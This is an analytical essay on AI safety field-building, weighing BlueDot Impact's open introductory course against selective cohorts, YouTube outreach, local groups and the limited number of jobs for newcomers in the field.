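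A third argument is that many capable people will never find the field unless someone looks for them. The best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. One of its grantmakers argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that bringing people into the field is badly undervalued. In 2023, the grantmaker's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first (25%), followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (20%). Only five people named the online course that BlueDot grew out of.

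Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, so it has a stake in the answer. It acknowledges that its survey team found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and that respondents may have named its grantees because they knew who was running the survey. Most of the answers also reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when BlueDot barely existed. The team mostly surveyed people who had stayed interested, so it cannot tell how many others went to the same groups and talks and then did nothing.

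Outreach can also be targeted, and at least one programme recruited better that way. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) is an organiser's account of a San Francisco programme for people who want to found AI safety organisations. Posting about it "absolutely everywhere" brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. The team then went looking for suitable people and soon had 30 strong participants, with more good applicants than places.

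The last argument for breadth is about voters rather than careers. Governments will make decisions about AI on behalf of people who mostly know little about it, and voters who understand the subject can press for better decisions. The obvious objection is that people forget most of what they hear and seldom act on the rest. Even if they do act, a 90-minute course may not be the cheapest way to reach them.

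### Videos as a rival

YouTube is the clearest alternative. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), estimated how much attention AI safety channels get for their money, using this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three terms are subjective weights. "Audience" is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence. "Fidelity" measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 depending on how closely the message matches what the person making the estimate wants viewers to hear.

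Abramovitch found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. Paying people the global average wage to watch would buy about 10 ordinary minutes per dollar, and advertising existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8.

The same method gives a rough target for The Future of AI. If every weight is 1, each student who finishes the course contributes 90 minutes, and BlueDot would have to recruit and teach that student for 30 to 60 cents to match a good channel. If its students deserve the audience weight of 12 that Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers, BlueDot could spend $3.60 to $7.20 on each, a bigger difference than it could make by changing its advertising.

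The data were also unreliable. One creator replied that Abramovitch had got the viewing time and costs of their short clips wrong, and that the correct numbers gave 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. The same creator argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that minutes are the wrong measure if the goal is action. A small channel, Siliconversations, made a video almost entirely about emailing elected representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. The creator believes that a much more polished video on another channel, which had 1.4 million views, led to far fewer emails.

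If BlueDot wants its open course to inform the public, it could give students a small task that does not involve changing careers, and count how many complete it. The course may have an advantage over video because students have to stop and answer questions. BlueDot could test this by comparing what students and viewers remember.

### The case for selectivity

If a few participants account for most of what a course achieves, BlueDot should concentrate on finding them. Some experienced organisers argue that quality matters more than quantity and would market to people who are exceptional in some way. *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a page by the research training programme MATS for its applicants, lists projects that Dewi would like to mentor. One similar project is to persuade a particular high-value group to commit to AI safety, such as elite military units, maths olympiad winners or product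 managers at fast-growing start-ups.

Selective cohorts work only if recruiters can recognise the right people in advance, and BlueDot's application scores have only weakly predicted who would do good projects. Supporters of wide marketing reply that a general course will attract some exceptional people along with everyone else, which may be true, but someone still has to identify them later.

A second argument is that people change more in a group than on their own. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) gives some evidence. From March to May 2025, its organisers taught 21 people in Sydney and Melbourne, chosen from 46 applicants. Participants spent 14 Saturdays together, working in pairs through an existing technical curriculum and then on projects of their own. Nineteen finished. On average, they put their chances of completing the same curriculum alone at 41.8%.

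People who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate how well they would have managed without it. TARA also took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and returned A$165 to those who finished, which must have encouraged people to finish. It cost about A$900 per person even with volunteer organisers, and the course was much harder than either of BlueDot's short ones. So the result is weak evidence about whether someone needs a group to get through 90 minutes of videos.

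Groups probably matter most for what happens after a course ends. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits students in Harvard's AI safety group who kept urging Wu to apply for things. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a conversation at a student retreat may have led to the job there. A self-paced course has no equivalent to these contacts. Still, several interviewees first became interested in AI safety through books or blogs, and 11% of those surveyed in 2023 listed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing among their main influences.

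### How many newcomers can the field take?

The most practical argument for selectivity is that a field's employers, mentors and funders can take on only a limited number of newcomers. If there are few openings, wide recruitment mostly produces disappointed applicants. AI safety fellowships already reject hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of people per round.

BlueDot's popularity can make this worse. In 2026 an applicant collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations in the field and found that almost half of them recommended BlueDot. That is good advice for beginners, but it gives no next step to people who have already taken every BlueDot course. Some organisations tailor their rejections better. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach.

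Hiring managers, meanwhile, struggle to find people who can lead work independently and "hit the ground running", according to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. So there can be too many applicants but too few suitable ones. A short introduction does not give anyone a track record, but it can help people who already have one. Several respondents in 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give people with one to three years of relevant experience enough background for jobs outside technical research.

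One answer to the shortage of places is to create more. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and the grantmaker argues that many people about to join established research or policy organisations would do more good by starting or building organisations that recruit and train others. The reasoning is that bringing in one equally able friend for a whole career nearly doubles your impact. But this assumes the friend will have useful work to do. If they take a job that an equally good applicant would have had, the field gains very little.

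New organisations ease that problem, but they need experienced founders and managers, who are scarce. Grants for career changes give newcomers time to build a record, but they still need an employer when the money runs out. Programmes that can grow cheaply may help more. Kairos supports university groups and runs a remote research mentorship programme, which expected to accept well over 500 mentees in its next round. It has traced around 80 past participants to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, though it is unclear how many would have found such jobs anyway.

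AI may reduce openings in the field. One commenter on the grantmaker's article guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already put less effort into recruiting beginners, but accepted that this applies much less to policy and communications. The grantmaker was asked separately whether recruiting still makes sense if powerful AI arrives soon, and answered that some university students have gone from first contact with the field to useful work in under a year. Another commenter worried about people with long experience of other good causes who feel pressed to switch. This pressure is a real drawback of recruiting widely, and recruiters who count only new entrants will miss it.

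### Local groups or BlueDot

When someone proposes an AI safety course for their own city or country, grantmakers and experienced organisers often ask why they don't just send people to BlueDot. The question is fair, because BlueDot has better materials than most volunteers could write, runs courses often and can spread its costs over thousands of students. Technical AI safety is also much the same everywhere, so there is no special need for a Hungarian or Texan version.

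Critics of the question reply that local groups do more than teach. An organiser in Brussels can tell a newcomer which policy offices to approach, and beginners who run a group learn to manage people and projects, skills the field lacks. BlueDot grew out of a local group in Cambridge. Local courses can also take people whom BlueDot rejects or who miss its deadlines, as one run from Hungary has, and they can be cheap. One volunteer network had taught about 400 people by early 2025 for the price of a video-call subscription.

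The critics mostly accept that people should go to BlueDot if no local group can serve them well. For example, a 40-year-old lawyer would probably not enjoy being the only professional in a local group of students. Dewi agrees with much of the criticism and would welcome a competitor that pushed BlueDot to improve.

People don't have to choose one or the other. By 2024, about 100 student groups were running their own versions of BlueDot's courses. BlueDot complained that these groups used outdated materials and spent hundreds of hours on administration, and it planned to share its course platform with them. In November 2026, AI Safety Montréal began teaching BlueDot's current curriculum in its *AGI Strategy course*, to 10 to 12 people over five Monday evenings, in English or French. Courses like this give students professional materials and people they can meet again, and are probably the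 best answer to the dispute wherever someone is willing to organise them.

### How BlueDot's position has changed

In 2024, BlueDot Impact asked donors for $5 million to train "influential decision-makers" in governments and technology companies. It argued that governments struggled to attract talent while technology companies raced each other. In a post from around that time, it discouraged people who could not spare the required five hours a week from applying.

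A year later, BlueDot Impact had a much larger goal. It called for "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers", and advertised for an engineer to build products that would train more than 100,000 people a year. The Future of AI, the open first level of its new courses, fits the goal of this period best.

By 2026, BlueDot had turned its attention to what people do after a course. It wrote in a profile for a job board that "training alone isn't enough", and titled a November blog post "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". It now aims to find people who could help and get them working full-time on important problems, and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to help them change career or start projects.

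BlueDot still wants to reach more people. According to *Work with us*, a recruitment page from the same period, staff might spend a day improving job placement or working out how to "reach ten times more people". But BlueDot now seems to value a larger audience mainly as a source of workers. Its *About us* page describes its courses as "cohort-based", which excludes The Future of AI.

### An open course alongside selective ones

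As a compromise, BlueDot keeps one course open to everyone and selects people for the rest. This can satisfy both sides if the open course is worth taking for its own sake. Most students will stop there, so it should leave them with a fair picture of the subject, including the case that transformative AI may be a long way off. It also has to show the few who want more where to go next. Strong applicants must still be able to skip it so that it doesn't delay them.

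In 2025 BlueDot had between five and seven staff, so one person working on an introductory course for months took up a large share of its staff time. It now has 20 staff and plans to grow to 50 within a year, which makes the course much easier to maintain. Advertising the course is harder to justify than maintaining it. If BlueDot pays to attract people who will never apply for anything, it should be able to show that they learn more per dollar than they would from a good video.

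The open course could also attract more applicants to AGI Strategy than BlueDot can teach. Suppose 100,000 people finished it and 1% then applied. To teach all 1,000 in its usual groups of about nine, BlueDot would need about 110 more groups, each with a facilitator. Otherwise, it would have spent money recruiting people it then had to reject. Local groups could take some of them, but teaching all 1,000 would require more than 80 groups like Montréal's, which teaches 12 people at a time.
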